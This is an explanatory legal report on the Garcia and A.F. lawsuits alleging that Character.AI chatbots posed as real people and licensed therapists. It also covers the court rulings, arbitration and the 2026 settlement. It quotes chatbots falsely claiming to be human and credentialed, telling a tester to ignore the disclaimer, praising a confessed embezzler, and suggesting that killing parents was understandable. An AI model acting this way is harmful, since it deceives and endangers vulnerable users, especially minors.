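# Claims that Character.AI chatbots posed as licensed therapists and real people: the Garcia and A.F. lawsuits and what followed

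## Therapist chatbots on Character.AI and the laws they may break

Character.AI is an app for talking with chatbot personas, which it calls Characters. Some imitate celebrities or fictional characters, and others have job titles such as tutor, psychologist or therapist. The app runs on phones and in a web browser, and is free, with an optional $9.99 monthly subscription. Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued its maker in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), reports more than 10 million downloads and alleges, among many other things, that the company programmed its product to pass itself off as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist. Two Texas families made the same allegation that December, and state officials have since taken it up.

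Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, has its main office in Menlo Park, California. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in November 2021 after leaving Google, where they had worked on LaMDA, a language model for dialogue. They opened the app to the public in September 2022. In August 2024, Google hired both men back and licensed Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal. The Garcia and A.F. lawsuits also name the founders and Google as defendants.

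The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the cases together. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, uses product liability law against social media companies. The Tech Justice Law Project describes its work as "strategic tech accountability litigation" in its press release on the Florida case, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center and Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project signed Garcia's complaint. The Texas complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), repeats long passages of Garcia's word for word, including most of the general case against therapist Characters.

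### Who writes a Character's words

Users make Characters by filling in a form. The user picks a name and a picture, adds a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters, and may write a greeting to open each conversation. A longer free-text field, the "definition", most often contains sample dialogue. The user also chooses a voice and decides whether the Character will be public, private or open only to people with the link. The company's language model then uses the form as context to write the replies. The creator can see how many people have talked to the Character but cannot see what anyone said.

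The app shows the creator's username beside a chatbot's greeting because, in the company's words, "the system did not generate this text". Garcia's lawyers inferred from this that the company's system generates everything else.

They also tried to show that the model doesn't reliably follow what a creator writes in the form. In June 2024 a tester, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, made three Characters and gave each a written prohibition. "Beth Dutton", after the television series *Yellowstone*, was to stay out of any romance, and the model broke that rule within a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson", a defender of the Montana countryside, was never to tell a story, but told one about Montana as soon as the tester asked. "Clean Talker" was never to curse, but listed curse words on request. In a new chat it hesitated, then gave some anyway. According to the *Garcia* complaint, patterns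 in the training data influence a language model more than a creator's specifications do, and developers tune models to be agreeable. A user's direct request can therefore override a creator's earlier instruction.

The test covered only three Characters, and the plaintiff's side designed it and spent about two hours on all its testing. It shows that a Character may not always follow a written rule, but not that the form has no effect. Clean Talker's reluctance on the second try presumably came from its definition, and Garcia's lawyers concede that a recognisable name such as "Albert Einstein" may shape the replies. This matters a good deal for therapist Characters, because a user who types "Psychologist" into the name field supplies the title, and the model then responds in that role.

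Authorship matters partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects an online service from suits over information somebody else provided. Both complaints therefore assert that the app is itself an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates or develops the content. Authorship also matters because the plaintiffs in a deception claim must show who did the deceiving. If a false credential is part of a user's role-play, the company can argue that it merely hosted it. The company has a much harder time disowning the words "I am a real person" if its own model composed them. The plaintiffs' position looks strong for the chatbots' replies and weaker for the Characters' names and greetings, except where the company went on to recommend the Character.

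### The evidence both complaints share

The company did recommend the Character in the most direct of the shared exchanges. A second tester opened an account on 15 August 2024 and gave a birth date exactly 13 years earlier. The plaintiffs say the industry knows such a date is probably false, and allege that companies accept it to get around their own age minimums. (A guide to the app on Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, also warns that users can easily fake the date of birth they enter.) The Characters that the app featured for this new account included "Mental Health Helper". The tester asked whether it was a real doctor and could help. It replied, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot," and went on to call itself a mental health helper.

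The claim to be human is false on any reading. The claim to be a doctor is less clear, because the "yes" may not answer that part of the question, and neither complaint ties the title "mental health helper" to a licence. The exchange therefore supports the real-person allegation better than the licensed-therapist one. For the therapist allegation, each suit also cites its own Characters with more specific credentials.

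Both complaints allege that "many if not most" Characters insist they are real when asked, but neither gives a count. The plaintiffs connect this behaviour to anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make software seem human: the typing dots of a messaging app, stutters, fillers such as "Uhm", and, since June 2024, two-way voice calls. None of these features is a false statement in itself, but the plaintiffs argue that they make the Characters' false claims to be real believable.

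The plaintiffs also quote people behind the company. On a podcast in August 2023, Shazeer said that the company kept hearing from users about "a video game character who is now my new therapist". He evidently knew, more than a year before the suits, that people were using Characters this way, which supports the claim of deception. But the remark also weakens that claim, because a user who says "video game character" has understood that no human is on the other end.

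The investor's post is even weaker evidence of impersonation. In *Investing in Character.AI*, Sarah Wang (2023) announced that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was backing the company, and repeated her husband's joke that "your AI Life Coach" had finally got her to sleep more and stress less. The plaintiffs say the post promotes a Character that holds itself out as a life coach. But Wang calls it an AI, and neither complaint invokes a licensing law for life coaches. The post is, however, decent evidence that the app's backers sold it as emotional support.

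The company did display a disclaimer on the chat screen, in small type: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The plaintiffs call the line deliberately hard to see and complain that the Characters then contradict it. The line also didn't say whether a person or a program was writing the words. By 3 November 2024, within two weeks of the Florida filing, the company had changed the wording to address this. According to the *A.F.* complaint, it now described the Character as "an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", asked users to "treat everything it says as fiction", and warned that "What is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice." The colour changed from orange to white, but the size and position stayed the same. When a tester asked a Character about the new notice, it still claimed to be "a real person" and said the notice might be something the company was trying out.

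A central dispute is how far a disclaimer can offset a chatbot's false claim to be a real person or a licensed therapist. A company can fairly argue that a reasonable adult who reads "not a real person" at the top of a screen knows the chat is fiction. The plaintiffs' best reply, which is strongest when the user is 13, is that a user who asks "are you real?" has probably seen the notice and is checking it, and the product then gives the wrong answer.

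### Licensing law and consumer-protection law

Licensing statutes reserve certain work for people who have proved their training. According to the Texas plaintiffs, a psychologist in that state needs a graduate degree and at least 1,750 hours of supervised work, and must pass two examinations. Licensing statutes commonly forbid unlicensed practice, which means doing the reserved work without a licence. Many also forbid holding out, which means presenting oneself to the public as a licensed professional, whether or not any treatment follows. The plaintiffs say the Texas psychology board counts both as unlicensed activity, whether someone practises psychotherapy without a licence or merely uses a title such as "psychologist" or "counselor" without one.

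Holding out fits the facts about chatbots better than unlicensed practice does, because a transcript can prove it and nobody has to settle whether a language model can practise psychotherapy. The authorship question remains, since either the company or the user who wrote the title might have done the holding out. Licensing boards and prosecutors do most of the enforcing. They aim to stop or punish the conduct and do not normally seek compensation for a family.

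Consumer-protection statutes apply to business conduct in general and often let injured people sue. The relevant ones here are Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) and the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA). According to Garcia's lawyers, a practice is deceptive under the Florida act if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. The act also covers unfair practices, which offend established public policy and are unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. The Texas act also lists specific violations, including representing that services are of a particular standard or quality when they are of another.

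Consumer protection statutes cover the allegation that chatbots posed as real people, but licensing statutes don't, because a chatbot that claims to be human may mislead a consumer even if it never mentions therapy. But a licensing board that pursues someone for using a forbidden title doesn't have to show that anyone lost anything, while a private plaintiff who wants damages has to show a loss and trace it to the deception.

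A parent generally cannot sue a company just for breaking a licensing statute, but can use the breach to support another claim. In a claim under a consumer statute, the missing licence helps to show that the therapist label was misleading or that the practice offends public policy. The parent could instead claim negligence per se. A negligence plaintiff ordinarily has to persuade the court that the defendant was careless, but in negligence per se the breach of a safety statute counts as carelessness if the plaintiff belongs to the class of people the statute protects and suffered the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

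Someone who confides in a fake therapist seems to fit that description well enough. Causation is harder to prove, because the lack of a licence does not show that the advice was bad or that it caused the harm.

Neither complaint bases its negligence per se count on the licensing laws. Both counts rest only on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Garcia instead makes her licensing argument in the FDUTPA count, citing sections 455.228 and 491.006 of the Florida Statutes. The Texas complaint's opening summary does list the "provision of mental health services without a license" among the grounds for negligence per se, but the count itself, about a hundred pages later, leaves it out. The alleged licensing breach, of section 503.452 of the Texas Occupations Code, appears in the DTPA count instead. The lawyers may have changed their minds or forgotten to include it. Both complaints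 also list unlicensed psychotherapy among the dangers of a defectively designed product, but as a hazard rather than a statutory violation. As pleaded, the licensing statutes help these families only if their consumer-protection claims survive.

### What a motion to dismiss decides

An early test for a claim is the motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end the claim before anyone has gathered evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) sets out the standard. The judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the result is a claim "plausible on its face". For example, the judge must assume that a Character replied "I'm not a bot", but does not have to accept that the company thereby practised psychotherapy without a licence,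 because that is a legal conclusion.

Judge Anne Conway was repeating allegations from Garcia's amended complaint when she wrote that custom Characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data" and that many Characters insist they are real people. She assumed the allegations were true, as the rules require, and the company had not yet had to answer them with evidence.

A claim that survives goes on to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other, and then perhaps to trial. At trial, a plaintiff with a therapist claim would have to prove what the Character said, that it was likely to mislead a reasonable user despite the disclaimer, and that a loss followed. Legal questions can stay open too. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", according to WUFT (2025), a Florida public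 broadcaster, so the answer could change later. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman read the decision as largely a defeat for the defendants, but warned that intermediate wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

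## The Florida suit: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. He spent most of his time on the app with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He also talked to "Are You Feeling Lonely", according to The Verge Today's *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024), and to a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). Garcia's lawyers said the therapist Character had received at least 27.4 million chats. That figure covers all its users, so it doesn't measure how much Sewell relied on it.

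The impersonation claims were awkward from the start because the Character that claimed a licence seems to have played a small part in Sewell's use of the app, and the Character he wrote about loving was a fictional queen.

### The deceptive-practices count

Garcia's lawyers filed the suit on 22 October 2024. The summary at the front of *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2024) lists her claims as product liability, negligence, negligence per se, wrongful death and survivorship, loss of her son's companionship, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). The FDUTPA count includes the allegation of unlicensed practice of psychotherapy, which is not a separate claim.

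That count alleges two kinds of impersonation. One is that the company passed its chatbots off as human by building and promoting Characters that insist they are real people. Garcia's lawyers say this is misleading, especially to the young. They also call it a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make, in this case staying on the app, paying for a subscription and handing over personal data. The dark-pattern argument identifies a loss that an ordinary consumer could suffer, separate from Sewell's death.

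The other allegation concerns Characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist", with advertised expertise in treatments such as CBT and EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a trauma therapy). According to the complaint, the company represented that these Characters "operate like a human psychologist or therapist", but had not tested whether their output matched that of a licensed psychotherapist and had not hired any psychotherapists to find out. The lawyers made the last two claims "upon information and belief", which means they expected to find supporting evidence but did not yet have it.

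The wording closely follows that of a case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had announced a month earlier. The case was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle.

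Garcia's lawyers had good reason to borrow from the FTC, because Florida courts give considerable weight to federal interpretations of the FTC Act in deciding what is deceptive under FDUTPA. The analogy also avoids the hard question of whether a chatbot can practise psychotherapy. The FTC had to show only that DoNotPay had advertised a level of quality it couldn't back up, not that it had practised law without a licence.

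But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because DoNotPay wrote its own advertising, whereas users supply the names and descriptions of the Characters they create. DoNotPay also settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. And the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead without showing that it misled anyone, but Garcia had to show that the deception had harmed her son.

The count turns to licensing law only at the end of the therapist allegation. It says that section 455.228 of the Florida Statutes prohibits unlicensed practice of a profession, and that the company did not register under section 491.006 before presenting its chatbots as genuine psychotherapy. Neither section is an obvious choice, because section 455.228 mainly sets out how a state department can penalise unlicensed practitioners and order them to stop, and section 491.006 mainly deals with therapists and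 counsellors already licensed in another state. Section 491.012, which makes it an offence to use the title "psychotherapist" without a licence, would fit the facts better.

Garcia filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, which AEI, a Washington think tank, described as "slightly amended". The impersonation claims stayed much the same. The complaint still alleged that the app promoted Characters who insisted they were real, and that purported mental health professionals were among the Characters it recommended most often. It still had no separate count for unlicensed practice.

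### The ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies, its founders and Google all moved to dismiss. In an *Order* (2025) signed on 20 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of their arguments. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request. All the other claims went forward, including the FDUTPA count.

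A FDUTPA plaintiff must plead a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Florida courts also require the plaintiff to have been "aggrieved" by the act, so a misleading statement that never affected the plaintiff is not enough. Conway also applied a stricter federal rule for claims that resemble fraud, which requires the plaintiff to specify the statement, who made it, when and where, how it misled the plaintiff, and what the defendant gained.

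The company objected that Garcia had not alleged that Sewell was aggrieved by any deception. Conway first considered the deception itself and found that, at this stage, Garcia had pleaded "several instances" of it in enough detail. She cited the Characters that insist they are real people and those labelled as psychologists and therapists.

The judge was fairly lenient about how much detail the complaint had to give. Her order lists what the fraud rule requires but doesn't check the complaint against each item. The passages it quotes on this point describe Characters in general and don't give the date and wording of a false statement to Sewell.

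Conway then considered separately whether each alleged deception had affected Sewell. She found that Garcia had alleged, "both specifically and by implication", that he believed the Characters were real. Conway cited a passage stating that he lacked "the maturity or neurological capacity" to understand that the Daenerys chatbot was not real. But Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist Characters were "actually licensed". Her amended complaint stated only that one of them had "purported to provide licensed mental health advice" to him. Conway concluded that Garcia had properly pleaded that Sewell was aggrieved by the "anthropomorphic design decisions", and let the count proceed on that basis.

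The therapist allegation therefore survived only in part. Conway did not strike it out, and she counted the therapist labels as deceptive conduct, but she did not find that they had harmed Sewell. The count survived because of the real-person allegation. Had the case continued, the company could have argued that the false licence was irrelevant to this family, even if it deceived other users.

Conway also did not consider whether a chatbot can practise psychotherapy, so *Garcia* is not a ruling on unlicensed therapy by AI. Her order mentions neither the two licensing statutes Garcia cited nor DoNotPay.

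### Whether Sewell believed it

Whether Sewell's belief should matter this much is debatable. In *Davis v. Powertel* (2000), a Florida appeals court held that a FDUTPA plaintiff need not show actual reliance on the misleading statement, only that it was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. Garcia could therefore have argued that the word "licensed" would probably mislead a reasonable 14-year-old, especially as the app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. Still, it is hard to see how a false claim to be licensed could have caused a loss if Sewell took no notice of it.

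Sewell's parents had taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. The company might have argued that a boy with a real therapist could tell one from a chatbot. Garcia might have replied that being in treatment made him more likely to take a "licensed" Character seriously.

Sewell's chats with the therapist Character would have been the best evidence, and Garcia's public statements do not make up for their absence. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as "a psychotherapist falsely claiming to be licensed". This describes what the chatbot claimed, not what Sewell believed. She also said that she had not been allowed to see his final messages because the company treated them as trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them.

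Garcia's lawyers could have added the missing allegation in their second amended complaint, filed on 1 July 2025. In a brief that September, they told the court that the new complaint repeated the earlier allegations. But they were discussing the founders' control of the company and the cause of Sewell's death, so they may still have added something about the therapist. In the same brief, they said their most significant evidence of causation so far was a message that Sewell sent to a fictional Character minutes before he died. If that was their best evidence, the therapist Character was probably never going to be central to a trial about his death.

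The FDUTPA count named the founders and Google as well as Character Technologies. In the September brief, Garcia's lawyers argued that individuals who took a direct part in the deceptive dealings are personally liable under the act. Noam Shazeer disputed that a Florida court had jurisdiction over him, and the two sides were still arguing about it in December 2025, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

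### An exclusion for injury and death

Section 501.212 of the Florida Statutes excludes claims for personal injury or death from FDUTPA, which looks like an obvious problem for a FDUTPA count in a suit over a suicide. But Conway never mentions the exclusion in her order, and the only FDUTPA-specific objection she attributes to the defendants is about whether Sewell was aggrieved.

The exclusion would not necessarily have ended the claim. Sewell paid for a subscription from late 2023 until his death, and the FDUTPA count concerns the marketing and sale of subscriptions. Money lost to a deceptive sale is an ordinary consumer loss, but a few months of fees would have been a tiny sum. Florida courts usually measure actual damages under the act as the difference in value between what the consumer was promised and what they got, which would not cover grief or the loss of a child.

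Garcia asked for much more than that elsewhere in the complaint. Her wrongful-death count lists the subscription, the cost of Sewell's mental health treatment, the disruption to his schooling and any punitive damages he could have claimed. She also wanted an injunction, and proposed remedies under the unjust enrichment count as drastic as deleting models trained on improperly obtained data from children. The large sums depended on the product liability and negligence claims. FDUTPA was probably more useful to her for getting the deception before a jury, and perhaps for changing how the app worked, than for recovering money.

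### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, including the one under FDUTPA, because the chatbots' output is speech and users have a right to receive it. In its January 2025 motion, the company invoked "the rights of millions of C.AI users", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

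Conway agreed with part of this. She noted that a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, but that a business can sometimes assert the rights of its customers. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law that discriminated against young men buying beer. So the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, if the chatbot's output was speech.

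The defendants relied on analogies for that second step. They argued that courts protect video games and that talking to a Character resembles talking to a computer-controlled figure in a game. Conway replied that they had not explained how the two are alike in the respects that matter. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the defendants had not said why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same.

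Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to remove certain views from an AI tool that itself determines what is "hateful". She wondered whether any human had made an expressive choice when the AI tool decides. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's AI tool "at this stage", and declined to hold that it was speech.

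That left the question open, and supporters of the suit have sometimes overstated the result. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* says the judge "correctly concluded" that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but she was more tentative. Her decision was closer to what a University of Colorado law clinic had requested in a brief for three youth groups. The clinic argued that the output lacks human intent but also that the court needed a factual record to decide the matter (Grigic, *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*).

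The sharpest criticism came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group in Philadelphia. Its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". FIRE argues that people use AI to express themselves as they use any other tool, and that the Constitution protects the result. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal before the case ended, and FIRE filed a brief supporting the request. A court can allow such an appeal when settling an important and debatable point of law might end the case much sooner.

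FIRE's position is strong when someone uses a model to write an essay or a story, because a person chooses and adopts the words. It is harder to apply to a Character's reply in a private chat, because the company doesn't know what the model will say, the Character's creator never sees the reply, and the user didn't write it. But Conway's approach also has a problem. If speech depends on a human choice behind each sentence, the government could censor a chatbot's political opinions without raising any First Amendment issue, and few people would be comfortable with that. The listener's interest in hearing the words seems to deserve some weight regardless of who or what wrote them.

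The dispute may matter less for the impersonation claims than for the rest of the suit. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state can punish a company for lying about what it sells even if the lie is speech. Character Technologies would have had to argue that "I am a real person" was a line in a fiction and not a statement about the product. That argument is plausible for Daenerys, but much less so for a Character that offers help with a user's actual problems and describes itself as licensed.

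Conway's reasoning on product liability may also help explain why anthropomorphic design was a safer basis for Garcia's claims. Conway allowed the product liability claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Human mannerisms programmed into every Character count as design under that approach. A chatbot's claim to have a therapist's credentials is closer to content, so an argument based on it would have been more vulnerable if a later court had decided that the output was speech.

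### Settlement

Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, acknowledged after the ruling that the court "did not pick winners or losers", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No court ever decided who should win, and in the first week of January 2026, filings showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements.

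Conway dismissed the Florida case on 7 January, according to Legal Newsline. *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that she did so after learning of the settlement. The Social Media Victims Law Center said that, as of 13 January, it had settled all the claims it had brought against Character Technologies, the founders and Google over harm to children on the app. It called this a "comprehensive settlement in principle", which suggests that some details remained to be settled. In February, Law360 still described the Florida settlement as pending, while an Orlando law firm fought for a share of the fees. Judges often dismiss a case after the parties report a deal but before they finish the paperwork, which would explain why the settlement was still pending after the dismissal.

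There is no public sign that the company admitted anything. The law center's statement contains no admission and credits Character Technologies with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The company declined to comment on the day the news broke, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Because the case settled, Conway's order is the furthest the Florida suit got toward deciding whether chatbots that pose as people or therapists break consumer law, and it does not bind other courts.

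Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy can delay or reduce what a company pays on its debts, including any settlement money Character Technologies still owed the families at that point. Google's part in the settlement would give the families some protection, depending on how the secret terms divide the payments.

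## The Texas suit and the investigations that followed

Seven weeks after Garcia sued in Florida, two Texas mothers filed a similar case in federal court in Marshall under the initials A.F. and A.R. A.F.'s son J.F., who has autism, began using Character.AI at 15 and was 17 when she sued. A.R.'s daughter B.R. was 11. The families alleged that the app had exposed both children to sexual content, and that it had turned J.F. against his parents and led him to cut himself. Their lawyers also quoted what a "psychologist" Character had told J.F., whereas Garcia had alleged only in general terms that a Character claimed to give her son licensed advice.

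### What the "psychologist" told J.F.

The exchange appears in the *A.F.* complaint, formally titled *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). A Character "described and responding as a psychologist" told J.F. it was almost as if his parents had stolen his childhood, and added that they had deprived him of core memories most people have of growing up. The lawyers put this under the heading "C.AI Practiced Psychotherapy On J.F. Without A License".

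One screenshot is little evidence for that. The lawyers don't allege that this Character told J.F. it had a licence, or that he believed it did. But the remark is relevant to the question of harm, because a competent psychologist would be unlikely to say such a thing to a distressed teenager after hearing only his side, and because it fits the family's account that he came to hate his parents.

Other Characters went much further. One told J.F. that his parents didn't deserve to have children, and another suggested that killing his parents might be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. It would have been hard to show how much of the damage came from the "psychologist". His parents had also taken him to a real psychologist and other therapists, without success. When A.F. (2025) described her son's ordeal to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F*, she didn't mention the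 psychologist Character.

The evidence for B.R. was even weaker. The lawyers alleged that both children had talked to purported mental health professionals but quoted no message to B.R., as the company later pointed out. They said the company held the rest of the chat records, which they would need discovery to get.

### The two counts

The opening summary describes a negligence per se claim that includes a licensing ground and covers both Character Technologies and Google. The count itself omits the licensing ground and names only Character Technologies.

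The Texas lawyers made the licensing argument in the DTPA count, which names all the defendants and largely repeats Garcia's FDUTPA count. They added that therapist Characters sometimes encouraged distressed users to harm themselves. They also argued that voice calls made it easier to mistake a Character for someone qualified to give professional advice.

A private plaintiff under the DTPA generally has to show a deceptive act from the statute's own list and reliance on it. The lawyers cited three items from that list:

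- deceptive claims about the geographic origin of goods or services
- claims that services are of a particular standard or quality when they are of another
- failure to disclose information in order to draw a consumer into a transaction

Geographic origin has no obvious connection to the case. The lawyers left out another item on the list, causing confusion about the certification of services, which would have suited a fake therapist better. Similarly, the licensing provision they cited, section 503.452 of the Texas Occupations Code, concerns professional counsellors, while chapter 501 covers psychologists.

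Reliance was probably the bigger problem, because in Texas J.F.'s family would have had to show that he relied on the deception. In Florida, Garcia could at least argue that the test was only whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. The Texas act also defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease, and the complaint's account of the two children does not mention a subscription.

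However, the possible award was larger than in Florida. The families sought the cost of therapy, medical care and disrupted schooling, and asked for triple damages for economic loss and mental anguish. Texas law allows triple damages for mental anguish only if the defendant acted intentionally, so the families would have needed strong evidence of what the company knew.

### "Psychotherapist" and "Darwin Attorney"

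The lawyers' tests produced much clearer claims to false credentials than J.F.'s screenshot. On 29 November 2024, a tester asked a Character called "Psychotherapist" whether it was a real psychotherapist. It answered yes and claimed a master's degree in psychodynamic psychotherapy and 14 years of practice. When questioned further, it named a school in Copenhagen and described a one-year internship. The tester then mentioned living in Texas and asked whether it could still provide therapy. "Of course I can provide you with therapy regardless of where you live," it replied, and offered to start the session.

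This is close to a textbook case of holding out, because the Character used a restricted title, described a career to support it, and offered its services to a Texan. It never claimed a Texas licence, but the tester didn't ask about one. The answer about location was also wrong, because a therapist generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is.

Later in the same conversation, the tester posed as a 36-year-old man who was sexually abusing his 15-year-old niece. The Character said it would not report him to the police unless it saw an imminent threat of harm, and then said it saw none. Texas law requires mental health professionals to report suspected child abuse, but the Character had none of a therapist's legal duties.

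The lawyers also tested a Character called "Darwin Attorney", because Texas restricts who may claim to be a lawyer too. It said it had graduated from Duke's law school in 2021. When the tester pointed out that the notice at the start of the chat said the Character was not a real person, it answered, "I am a real person. I use ChatGPT to automate my responses." It also assured him that attorney-client privilege would protect anything he told it. After he confessed to embezzling $120,000, it praised his skill and quoted a fee of $360 an hour.

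The testers in both cases knew they were talking to software, so the transcripts show what the app would say to a user, not that it fooled anyone. They are also a small selection made by lawyers looking for bad answers. But the questions were ordinary ones a cautious client might ask.

### Can a disclaimer cure a false answer?

Both tests seem to have happened after the company strengthened its disclaimer in early November 2024. Darwin Attorney's answer is the more troubling because it explained away the disclaimer. Someone who believed the answer could accept that software was producing the text and still think a lawyer was responsible for it.

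Another Character, "Serial Killer", went further, telling a tester posing as a high-school student to ignore the disclaimer and claiming to be "absolutely 1000000% real". This may help the company, even though it looks like the most damning of the contradictions. Hardly anyone would expect to find a real serial killer answering questions on an app, and a fictional murderer who insists on being real is a familiar device. The company can argue that all its Characters stay in role in the same way.

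That defence is less convincing for a Character that offers a service. A user can enjoy a story about a murderer without believing it, but someone who asks a therapist Character about its training is usually deciding whether to trust its advice.

The company never had to answer these points in court in the Texas case, because its main response was to demand arbitration. Publicly, a spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in February 2025 that every chat carried a notice to treat the Character's words as fiction. Characters identified as a "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor", she said, carried an extra warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

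The extra warning is an improvement because it directly addresses the false credential, but a disclaimer isn't an automatic defence under consumer-protection law. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and the agency judges a practice aimed at children by its likely effect on them. The *A.F.* lawyers argued that Texas courts give considerable weight to the FTC's interpretations.

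A clear warning that stayed on the screen would probably defeat many claims by adults who never asked the Character about its credentials, but it would be a weaker defence against a user who asked and got a false answer. It would not have helped the company much against J.F. either, because his mother discovered the app in November 2023, a year before the wording changed, and the older notice stated only that everything Characters say is made up, without mentioning licences.

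### How the case left open court

On 10 March 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to send the families' claims to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. Google and the founders made the same request, relying on Character.AI's terms of service, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). (MLex is a regulatory news service.)

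In its motion, which A.F. attached to her testimony, the company said that J.F. had ticked a box accepting its terms when he opened his account in 2023, and that B.R. had signed up in 2024 through a page that linked to them. The terms required individual arbitration of all disputes. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and both mothers had tried to do so on their children's behalf. The company replied that a child's contract is valid until cancelled, and that under the terms an arbitrator, not the judge, had to decide any argument about enforceability, including whether the children were too young to be bound.

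As a fallback, the company also argued that a minor cannot cancel a contract and keep its benefits. It cited the families' own allegation that J.F. would return to the app at the first chance he got. Somebody had also used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the suit began. The families saw the children's attachment to the app as an addiction, but the company said this made no difference.

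Magistrate Judge Roy S. Payne granted the arbitration requests in April 2025. His brief order refers only to "reasons orally assigned", according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). He may well have accepted the argument that the arbitrator should decide, but he didn't give his grounds in the written order.

In her testimony that September, A.F. said the terms capped the company's liability at $100. She also said that the company refused to take part once the family began the arbitration, and that it made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice. This is her account alone, but the cap helps explain why the forum mattered so much, since the claims would have been almost worthless if an arbitrator had enforced it.

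By 1 October, at least one of the two families had obtained a partial award from the arbitrator and asked the judge to resume the case, as Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the claims fell outside the arbitration provision. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that the judge let one child's claims proceed later that month, but does not name the child.

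About eleven weeks later, in January 2026, the Texas families joined the wider settlement with Character.AI and Google. The settlement covered J.F.'s case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). No ruling on the Texas therapist claim has come to light. The known orders and the arbitrator's reported finding concern where the families could bring their claims.

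### The complaint to regulators

By then the American Psychological Association (APA), which represents psychologists, had asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that claim to be mental health professionals. In February 2025, months after the lawsuits were filed and before any judge had ruled on them, APA chief executive Arthur Evans cited the Florida and Texas boys' cases to an FTC panel, the *New York Times* reported.

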